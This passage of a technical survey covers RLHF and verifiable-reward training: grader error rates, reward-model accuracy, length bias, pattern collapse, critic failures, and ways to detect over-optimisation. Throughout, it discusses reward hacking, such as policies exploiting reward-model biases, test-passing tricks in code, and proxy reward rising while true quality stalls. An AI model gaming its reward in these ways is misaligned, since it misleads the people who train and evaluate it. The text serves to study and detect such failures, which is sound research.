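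RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. The gold reward did not rise correspondingly, because the reward model was inaccurate. An engineer who chose the model with the steepest of the four reward curves would have picked the one with the lowest leaderboard score.

This is strong evidence against reading a flat curve as a sign of an inaccurate reward model.

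The most accurate of the four reward models was not always the most useful either, and which one raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen and colleagues had already reported that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with highly accurate ones. Leaderboard scores also don't reflect any mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the policy's, and this mismatch lowered results in the *RewardBench 2* experiments.

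### Grading errors at a known rate

Replacing one learned reward model with another changes many things at once. Researchers have more control with a checking program, because they can leave its correct verdicts alone or reverse some of them at random. Two numbers then describe the grader. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

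J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

If the grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects, J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts everything, even if 90 per cent of the answers are correct and the grader is therefore right 90 per cent of the time. If an otherwise perfect grader reverses each verdict at random with probability q, J = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

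Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects learning under GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, and

speed at which p rises ∝ (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the gradient, as in the earlier example with two answers, and the other comes from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability.

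p rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. Errors therefore change how fast the policy learns, but not where it ends up unless they make the grader worse than chance. Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as a factor of 1/J, so with q = 0.4, J is 0.2 and training takes five times as long. With q = 0.5, the rewards carry no information about correctness.

The factor of 1/J is exact for random reversals only when the policy gets half its answers right. Otherwise the errors also increase σ, and learning slows further. The table gives the slowdown at a given moment compared with a perfect grader.

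| Reversal rate q | J | Half the answers correct | 1 in 10 correct | 1 in 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 3.9 times | 12 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 times | 8.2 times | 25 times |

Random errors slow learning most on hard problems, because nearly all the rewards go to wrong answers. If 1 answer in 100 is correct and q is 0.1, wrong answers receive 11 of every 12 rewards. The slowdown is the same when 99 answers in 100 are correct, so random errors also delay the final stage of learning.

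Random errors flatten the reward curve more than they slow the policy's learning. If the reward model misgrades a fraction q of answers at random, and the policy gets a fraction p right, the average plotted reward is q + J × p, where J = 1 − 2q. With q = 0.4, a policy that improves from 20 to 80 per cent correct raises the plotted reward only from 0.44 to 0.56. The policy also improves more slowly, so when about half the answers are correct, the curve's slope is J² times its normal value. That is 16 per cent of normal for q = 0.3 and 4 per cent for q = 0.4. Such a curve could easily look flat while the policy is learning, but checking a sample of answers with an accurate grader would show the progress.

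### How well the theory fits

The theory assumes small steps, averages over unlimited samples, no KL penalty, and errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. Rad and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so errors affect where training ends as well as how fast it proceeds. For example, suppose the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by σ, the penalty weight is 0.05, and the policy starts out solving a problem 1 per cent of the time. The best policy under the penalty solves it practically every time with a perfect grader, but only 36 per cent of the time with q = 0.4, however long training lasts.

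To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They ran GRPO for 1,410 steps with eight answers per problem, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table compares the measured gains with the starting speeds the formula gives for a policy at that level, with the error-free grader as 1.

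| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Predicted starting speed | Measured gain in accuracy | Gain relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | +8.0 points | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.52 | +5.8 points | 0.73 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.52 | +3.2 points | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.23 | +1.8 points | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.6 points | 0.08 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −0.07 | −12.6 points | −1.6 |

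The agreement is reasonable where J is positive, given that the calculation treats every problem as equally hard. The two graders with J = 0.3 also show that J alone doesn't determine the result. When most of the policy's answers are wrong, the grader that accepts many wrong answers mostly rewards wrong ones, while the grader that rejects most correct answers still rewards only correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts an advantage for the grader that never rejects a correct answer, which did worse. The larger σ early in training explains the result better.

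For J = −0.1, the formula predicts a drop in accuracy of well under one point, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers grew past the length limit as the policy worsened, and the software scored those answers zero, which would have pushed J even lower. Moving from slightly helpful to slightly misleading rewards may therefore do more harm than the theory implies.

The experiment also cannot confirm that noisy and error-free training reach the same final accuracy, because accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

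### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. Each time a problem came up, there was a probability q that they reversed every test result for all 16 answers. They then evaluated the policy on 90 other problems with the correct tests.

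| Reversal rate q | Average score late in training | Difference from no errors (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 0.1 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.2 | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.870 | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.4 | 0.806 | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | −53.5 points (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The starting model scored 0.487, so most of the improvement remained even at q = 0.4. At q = 0.5 the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better programming, because the researchers never reversed the 0.25 penalty for answers without a proper code block.

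Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems in which some of the reference answers were wrong. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all of them were. They also measured losses when 20 to 30 per cent were wrong, and found no safe error rate. When half the answers were wrong, five variants of GRPO did no better than the ordinary algorithm, even though one was designed to correct for errors and was given the true error rate.

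Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier work found that training on wrong answers did almost no harm. In the dataset behind one such claim, at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong reference answers were correct. After they removed these, training only on wrong reference answers did no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the required format.

Both teams quote error rates, but their errors behave differently. In Plesner's experiment, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. With q = 0.3, the grader would reverse the results about 10 of those times and report them correctly the other 23, so the average update still pointed in the correct direction. Reversing all the results in a group also flips the sign of every advantage, so the slowdown stays at 1/J for both easy and hard problems. A run with enough steps can recover most of the progress it loses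 to these reversals.

When a problem in Zhu and Kang's experiment had a wrong reference answer, the model never earned a reward for a correct answer and always earned one for a wrong answer that matched the reference. J is therefore negative for that problem, even if the average J across problems is high, and further training only makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

The same error rate can also give different values of J. If 10 per cent of the policy's wrong answers to a mislabelled problem match the wrong reference, J is −0.1 on mislabelled problems and 1 on the rest. With half the references wrong, the average J is therefore 0.45, while reversing half the verdicts at random gives 0. This fits the results at high error rates, where fixed wrong references did much less damage than random reversals. With half the references wrong, the five variants of GRPO finished 3.1 to 7.3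 per cent below error-free training, whereas Plesner's runs at q = 0.5 lost more than half their score.

So the kind of error probably explains why one group saw small losses followed by a collapse and the other saw a steady decline. The results at 10 per cent don't conflict, because a loss of 1.5 per cent is well within the range that Plesner and colleagues could not rule out. The experiments also differ in model, subject and difficulty, and neither group tested both kinds of error on the same problems, which would settle the matter directly.

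It also matters whether random errors are assigned to individual answers or to whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues made a separate decision for each answer with q = 0.1, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863, compared with 0.883 when one decision covered the whole group, though they had only two runs with separate decisions. Separate errors can give different rewards to equally correct answers. If all 16 answers are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.75 and each of the others gets +0.25. With q = 0.1, at least one such error occurs in 81 per cent of groups whose answers are all correct.

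Random errors in the reward look more harmful in short runs, because a policy that only learns more slowly has less time to catch up. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, found that reversing 25 per cent of rewards harmed both GRPO and their own algorithm, which estimates the contribution of each token separately. But they evaluated the policies trained on reversed rewards after 200 steps and those trained without errors after full training, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of less training.

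### Errors that a policy can learn

A learned reward model's errors are consistent, so they resemble wrong reference answers more than random reversals. A bias towards confident wording, for example, shifts the scores of thousands of answers in the same direction, and averaging over more samples will not remove it.

The least accurate of Razin's trained reward models ranked 58.7 per cent of the policy's pairs correctly. If its mistakes were random and independent, the average signal in each comparison would shrink to 2 × 0.587 − 1, or about 17 per cent of its value with perfect rankings, and the policy would learn nearly six times more slowly. The reward curve would be flatter still. But the policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes, which then raise the proxy reward. RM-Gemma-2B's steep curve is an example.

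The sign of J also doesn't reliably decide the outcome when errors are consistent. Suppose a policy solves a programming problem properly 1 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the time writes a wrong program that passes the tests by a trick. The rest of its answers fail. The grader accepts every correct program and about 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so J is 0.95, which is nearly perfect. Training will raise the reward from 0.06 towards 1. If proper solutions and tricks grow in proportion, only one answer in six will be correct at the end, and J will have fallen to 0 because every remaining wrong answer passes the tests. The outcome could be worse, because Rad and colleagues show that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever rewarded kind of answer was most common at the start, which here is the trick.

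Zhu and Kang found that when every reference answer was wrong, the average training reward was about 2.5 times as high as with correct references. The wrong answers were mistakes that the starting model itself had made, so the policy could match them easily. The policy's answers also became less varied, and its accuracy was lower.

Human mistakes in the data caused similar damage. The researchers corrected 62 per cent of a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Models trained on the original sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower than models trained on the corrected one.

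Plesner and colleagues came closest to testing a learned reward model. They replaced the test program with a language model that read each answer and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of the actual passes, but a larger share of the smaller judge's predicted passes were false. Each judge trained only one policy, and the two policies wrote different answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap in real scores came from those false passes.

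## Reports from full training runs: stalls, plateaus and sudden drops

Teams building a working assistant change the fine-tuning data, the reward model, the PPO settings and often the code all at once. Their reports are therefore weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments, which keep most of the pipeline fixed and change one part. But the reports describe failures that controlled experiments mostly miss, such as a reward curve that drops abruptly and never recovers. The most detailed reports on training with learned reward models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

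### How much a few runs can show

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI system that summarises Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes, using four random seeds for each, and published the failures. Two of the four runs with the smallest, 1-billion-parameter model ended badly over-optimised. All four runs used the same settings, though each seed also produced its own reward model. With only four runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7 to 93 per cent.

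A team with fewer seeds may miss a failure. If a setting fails in a quarter of runs, three runs have a 42 per cent chance of showing no failure. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used three seeds and kept the best model. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but if results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical run. Lin's team also described what went wrong during more than 20 tuning runs, but teams seldom publish failed runs, so nobody knows how common stalls and collapses are.

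### Accurate reward models that taught poorly

Zheng and colleagues tracked the accuracy of their reward models during training. Accuracy after 200 steps was already close to its level after 1,000 steps, about one full pass through the data. Yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step model. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, but they gave no figures for the PPO results and did not explain them.

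One possible explanation is that the 200-step model's scores were closer together. Further training may widen the gaps between scores without changing their order, and accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. Another possible explanation is that Zheng's team also used the reward model as the starting point for the critic, so stopping the reward model early left PPO with a less trained critic too. It would help separate these explanations to use the same critic for both reward models and multiply the 200-step model's scores until their spread matched that of the fully trained one.

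Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found a plateau across training runs. They made ten starting policies and ten reward models from Llama-2-7B by varying the amount of training data, then ran PPO on each pairing. GPT-4 graded the resulting policies' answers to technical questions. Better starting policies and better reward models generally led to better results up to a point, after which improving either made no further difference. These results don't show the shape of the reward curve within any single run.

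To look for the cause, Lu and colleagues first tested the policy and the reward model on the prompts used for PPO. The policy's answers were nearly as good as on its fine-tuning prompts, and the reward model could tell good answers in the dataset from bad ones. But the reward model was less reliable at judging answers that the policies had written. The researchers took two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts and asked human annotators which answer in each pair was better. The best reward model disagreed with the annotators on 35 to 40 per cent of pairs (the paper gives both figures).

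Some of that disagreement probably comes from the annotators' own inconsistency. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. If every annotator independently picks the better answer with the same probability, even a perfect reward model would disagree with a single annotator on 15 to 28 per cent of pairs.

Removing the prompts that produced mismatches improved the trained policy, and the improvement was statistically significant. Since annotating every prompt is expensive, Lu's team also developed an automatic estimate. For each prompt, it takes a good answer and several worse ones, and adds up

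probability that the policy writes the worse answer × amount by which its score exceeds the good answer's

A worse answer matters only if the reward model overrates it and the policy is likely to produce it. Filtering prompts with this estimate improved the result by 4.5 per cent. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance also found that training on a well-chosen subset of prompts could beat training on a larger set. Using larger models did not remove the mismatch.

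### When length supplies most of the gain

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (questions judged by people), Stack (technical questions ranked by votes) and RLCD (conversations with artificially generated preferences). They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. Answers moving into longer bins can't account for a rise within a bin.

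On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the rise in reward occurred within groups of answers of similar length. The figure was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The WebGPT reward model ranked 61.5 per cent of test pairs correctly. When the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. So the reward model had mostly learned to give longer answers higher scores.

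Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary PPO. The two methods were equally close on the other datasets. The judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model gave even longer text than the length formula did and won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to learn to write more descriptively.

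Their attempts to stop answers growing are especially relevant to flat reward curves:

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the score of long answers | No rise in reward | No rise in reward | Smaller rise |
| Leave long answers out of the update | Smaller rise | No rise in reward | No rise in reward |
| Triple the KL weight, from 0.04 to 0.12 | Smaller rise | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |

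In four of these nine cases, a reasonable precaution stopped the reward from rising at all. With standard PPO, the score from the same learned reward model had risen on all three datasets. The reward probably stalled because the model's scores differed mainly with length, so reward variance was low among answers of similar length. If the reward curve is flat after an engineer adds a length limit, the reward model may have had this weakness from the start.

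### Pattern collapse

Zheng's over-optimised policy wrote uniformly long answers, an example of what the paper calls pattern collapse, in which a policy settles on one narrow way of writing. Its scores developed a long tail, with some answers scoring far above the original range.

Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find measurements more useful than the score. They chose answer length, KL distance and perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in the policy's next-token predictions. If a policy typically gives the tokens it writes a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, while a probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2. In the collapsed run, length and KL distance rose, and perplexity fell because the policy gave very high probabilities to the tokens in its new pattern.

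Length and perplexity also moved in the same direction early in all their other PPO variants, including the stable ones. The researchers suspected a bias in the reward model. An early change in these measurements is a poor warning sign by itself, and whether the change continues is more informative.

Several precautions only delayed collapse. Strict clipping of the normalised scores kept a run steady for a while, but the measurements kept drifting, a sign that longer training would still end in collapse. Only a penalty based on KL distance or on the policy's randomness gave lasting stability. With a KL weight of 0.05 and several other changes, a run remained stable for 10,000 steps.

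Zheng's team also found that PPO could improve answers considerably while the KL distance stayed close to zero. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, annotators preferred the final model 62 per cent of the time and the starting model 5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. A policy can therefore have learned something even when its KL distance looks like zero on a plot.

In Huang's two failed runs, by contrast, the KL distance reached about 50 and 85 nats. With a KL weight of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points. The reward rose even with these penalties subtracted, so the raw scores must have risen by more than the penalties. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, rated these policies' summaries above human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces.

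The reward curve was not flat, even though the reward models for the smallest size were weak. They ranked about 63 per cent of validation pairs correctly and agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the two larger sizes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, used PPO to train a small model to combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Because the task has an exact answer, they could compare training against an exact checker with training against a learned reward model, a comparison that is impossible with human preferences. Accuracy rose throughout training with the checker, but with the reward model it rose for 2,500 steps, about half the run, and then fell below its starting level. Since the training algorithm worked well with correct rewards, the reward model almost certainly caused the decline.

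The reward model had looked excellent beforehand. When it picked the best of five answers from the starting model, it was right 60 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 61.9 per cent. It did much worse on types of puzzle that were missing from its training data. Picking from 20 answers, it was right 12.7 per cent of the time, less than half of the 26.9 per cent possible. As PPO changed the policy, the policy began to write answers unlike those the reward model had learned from.

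### Sudden drops

Lin's team saw a different failure while training a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. The reward fell suddenly, the average answer became shorter, and the policy refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. After such a drop, the run usually could not be saved. In the pattern collapse Zheng reported, by contrast, answers grew longer and the score kept rising.

In the training logs, the critic's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. This doesn't establish that the critic caused the collapse. If the critic correctly predicts a reward of 1 and the policy suddenly starts to write answers that score −2, the critic's squared error jumps to 9, even though its predictions were accurate until then. A rise in the loss is evidence that the critic caused the collapse only if the rise clearly comes first.

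Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, with no significant improvement. They then went back three iterations, replaced the critic with a new one, and trained it alone for one iteration before resuming. The run reached a much higher reward but collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations. The old critic may have contributed to the first collapse, but replacing it didn't prevent a second. The policy may already have been close to failure three iterations earlier, or one iteration may have been too little to train the new critic.

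More recent findings on the critic's role also conflict. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) ruled it out as the cause of failures on reasoning problems and attributed them to how the policy was updated. But a 2025 study of reasoning models traced a collapse directly to the critic.

### A critic that starts from the wrong place

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems through long written reasoning. A program checked the final answers, so there was no learned reward model with mistakes to exploit. With standard PPO, accuracy still fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter.

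The problem began with the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers. It tends to give unfinished answers low scores, and the earlier the answer is cut off, the lower the score. A critic must instead predict the final reward from any point in the answer, so a critic that starts this way predicts far too low a reward near the beginning.

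In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. If a critic gave the same values and PPO compared each one with the final reward of 0.65, the first token would have an advantage of 5.52 and the last would have almost none. The early tokens would get this bonus whether the summary was good or bad. Many PPO implementations then subtract the average advantage, which would make the advantages of late tokens negative, so training would discourage the policy from writing the later parts of long answers.

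PPO's setting λ causes another problem, because most implementations use it for the critic's training targets as well as for the advantages. The final reward's direct contribution to the target for an earlier token shrinks by a factor of λ for every token in between. With the usual λ of 0.95, about 7 per cent remains at 53 tokens from the end, the maximum length of Huang's summaries. At 200 tokens, about 0.004 per cent remains, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on the critic's targets for the early part of a long answer.

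This difference in length may explain why other teams had less trouble. Huang and colleagues recommend starting the critic from the reward model because it can improve the first updates. Zheng's team got similar results whether the critic started from the reward model or the fine-tuned language model, but they too found that training the critic before PPO made the run steadier.

Yuan and colleagues trained the critic first, on answers from a frozen policy, and the collapse in length disappeared. They also set λ to 1 for the critic while keeping it lower for the policy. The table shows average accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the same length limit in each case.

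| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, no separate λ | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ | 41.9% |

The benefit of strengthening the weak signal to the critic is less clear than the table suggests. The accuracy in the third row, 29.4 per cent, is the same as the paper reports with λ set to 1 for both the policy and the critic. If these are the same setting, the critic in that row already received the full signal, and the further gain of 12.5 points would come from less noisy advantages for the policy.

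For someone looking at a failed run, the important comparison is between the first and last rows. Both runs used the same correct rewards, so a better reward model could not have closed the gap between them.

### Penalties, step sizes and score scales

A KL penalty that is too heavy keeps the policy near its starting point, and the reward curve then looks much like one from a reward model that barely distinguishes between answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a strong penalty prevented their puzzle model from learning, while a weak one let its performance fall. In Singhal's runs, penalty weights above 0.12 interfered with training. Lin's team got usable results with weights from 0.05 to 0.3, and lower weights in that range gave higher final rewards. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward.

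These numbers don't transfer from one project to another because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, a KL weight of 0.05 lets the policy write the higher-scoring one at most 88 per cent of the time, while a weight of 0.3 limits it to 58 per cent. With a reward model whose score gaps were six times as wide, a weight of 0.3 would have the same effect as 0.05 does here.

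Rescaling the scores therefore changes the strength of the penalty, unless the engineer adjusts the weight to match. In one of Singhal's WebGPT runs, subtracting a running average from the scores and dividing by their standard deviation cut the rise in reward from 0.70 to 0.40, measured on the original scale. Answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. Simulated judges still rated the two policies about equally, despite the flatter reward curve. But on the other two datasets, the policy trained on rescaled scores did worse.

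Huang's team found something similar when they divided the rewards by their standard deviation. The policies wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often, but its preferences differed little between summaries of the same length. Zheng's team saw almost no effect from dividing by a running standard deviation. When they loosened the limits on normalised scores, the policies reached higher rewards, but human judges did not find them better.

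The learning rate can also stall or ruin a run. Lin's team found that a rate of 0.000001 was the best compromise between learning and stability. Zheng's team used half that rate for the policy, and Huang's used three times as much. Batch size varied even more. Lin's runs were unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 and worked best with 512, while Zheng's team trained successfully with 128 and Singhal's with 64. The teams used different models, data and code, so these figures are useful as starting points for a search, but we can't conclude from them that a particular setting is wrong.

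### Unfinished answers and mismatched probabilities

Huang's team trained its reward model to score summaries only at the special token that marks their end. If a summary reaches the length limit without that token, its score has no clear meaning, so the team gave every unfinished summary a fixed reward of −1, a practice they inferred from OpenAI's earlier work.

Giving a reward of −1 to every answer that reaches the length limit can flatten the reward curve by itself. Some training code uses the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill unused space in a batch, and then ignores that token during fine-tuning, so the model never learns to stop. If nearly all its answers reach the limit and receive −1, the policy has almost no differences in reward to learn from, however good the reward model is.

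A fixed reward of −1 for unfinished answers also works as a penalty only if finished answers usually score higher. In two examples from the paper, finished summaries by the smallest fine-tuned model scored about −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. With scores like these, a policy would get a higher reward by never finishing. Huang's final policies avoided this problem and learned to end their summaries, but the fixed value still needs to be checked against the scores of ordinary answers.

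Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a subtler fault. The same model can give the same token a probability of 0.10 in one calculation and 0.13 in the next. PPO would treat this as a 30 per cent change in the policy, even though the model had not been updated. With the usual clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with a positive advantage would stop contributing to the update. The measured KL distance becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang's team turned dropout off throughout training, which keeps the two probabilities equal until the policy changes.

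## Detecting over-optimisation while the score is still rising

Over-optimisation may not be visible in the training log, because the reward curve rises just as it would in a successful run. A poorly trained critic or a coding mistake usually does show up there, for example as a sudden fall in reward. Methods for detecting over-optimisation differ mainly in how much information they need from outside the reward model.

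### Why the reward curve cannot show the problem

Over-optimisation comes from bad answers that the reward model overrates, because training steers the policy away from the ones it scores low. As the policy produces more of these overrated answers, the reward curve rises.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes a reward model as compressing many qualities of an answer into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. If a valid proof and an invented one both score 2, a policy that learns to write valid proofs and a policy that learns to invent them produce identical reward curves, and analysing the curves cannot distinguish them. This compression can also flatten a curve if valid and invented proofs of the same result all score 2.

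Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rising score had no real improvement behind it. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with RLOO against reward models of similar size. The average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the gold reward. After putting both rewards on a common scale, they calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

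If the proxy reward rises by 1 and the gold reward by 0.6, 40 per cent of the proxy gain is unsupported. In one run, this unsupported share grew from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600. The gold reward stopped rising at about step 370, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, the final share was between 41 and 66 per cent.

The gold reward in these runs mostly levelled off instead of falling, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty. An alarm that triggers only when quality drops could therefore miss a long stretch of wasted training.

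### Comparisons by an outside judge

The most direct check is to have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, and have people or a stronger model compare its answers with the starting policy's. If the judge is reliable and the policy wins a shrinking share of these comparisons while the proxy reward keeps rising, the policy is over-optimising.

Small tests can miss a real decline. If the win rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent between two checkpoints, and the two measurements are independent, the fall is only about 1.3 standard errors with 300 prompts and about 2.4 with 1,000. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces this noise.

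In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a simple rule for acting on such tests. The software ends a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They compared this rule with two others. One stops a run when its training loss has almost stopped improving, and the other stops every RLHF run 65 per cent of the way through.

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | False alarms | Share of stopped runs that were failing |
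|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

These runs were all simulated, with curves generated from formulas rather than by training a language model. In 60 per cent of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose to the end, apart from random noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training logs.

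Training loss did poorly because of the simulator's design, which makes the loss level off at about the same time in failing and healthy runs. Stopping at a plateau picked out failing runs no better than stopping every RLHF run (last column of the table). The simulator also calculated the reward model's score from the loss, so a plateau in the reward curve would be equally uninformative there. These results don't establish whether the same is true of real runs.

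The false-alarm rates also seem to include healthy jobs that used no reward model, because a rule that stops every RLHF run would otherwise have a rate of 100 per cent. The rate for two consecutive falls would be about 2.3 per cent among healthy RLHF runs alone.

The rule is less reliable when the evaluation scores are noisy. When the standard deviation of the noise increased from 0.05 to 0.12, the share of failing runs the rule detected fell from 88.9 to 69.6 per cent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2 to 14 per cent. The simulated declines were between 0.10 and 0.30, so noise of 0.12 could hide many of them.

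The rule is also slow when evaluations are far apart. If quality peaks 65 per cent of the way through the run and evaluations come every 15 per cent, the second fall can't appear before 90 per cent. In the simulation, evaluating every 5 per cent of the run saved 24 per cent of the planned computing time, compared with 10 per cent at the default interval and less than 1 per cent with evaluations every 30 per cent.

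The rule would be unreliable on a plateau like the one in Wang's experiments. If quality is constant and each evaluation has independent noise, the chance that any three consecutive scores fall twice is one in six. Over six evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 51 per cent, so whether the rule stopped the run would be almost random. Comparing the gains in proxy reward and judged quality over a longer period works better on a plateau.

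An outside judge can also help interpret a flat reward curve. If judged quality is improving, the policy is learning even though the curve doesn't show it, which can happen when a grader makes many random errors. If judged quality is also flat, the policy may not be learning, but this test doesn't identify the cause.

### Auditing a sample of the training answers

Engineers can send a random sample of the policy's training answers to a better judge throughout the run, rather than waiting for a periodic test. Wang and colleagues, who call these checks audits, also used the results to change the reward in their experiments. They replaced each audited answer's proxy score with its gold score. If the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess.

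They varied the audit probability and adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed at 1. Because the gold reward was now part of the training, they used separate judge models to compare the final answers with the starting policy's.

| Share of answers audited | Fine per unit of excess | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
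| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Two judge models gave the same result separately. But nearly all the improvement came from raising the share of answers audited from 2 to 5 per cent, and auditing 20 per cent added only 0.6 points. Each setting was also run only three times, with one small policy and one reward model.

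There is reasonably good evidence that frequent, mild audits work better than rare, severe ones within this set-up, but the reason is less clear. With 2 per cent of answers audited, a few very large fines dominated the updates, which may have made training less stable. With 20 per cent audited, more answers received the more accurate gold reward, which may also explain the better result. Gold scores without fines added 1.4 points when 5 per cent of answers were audited, but there was no run without fines at 20 per cent.

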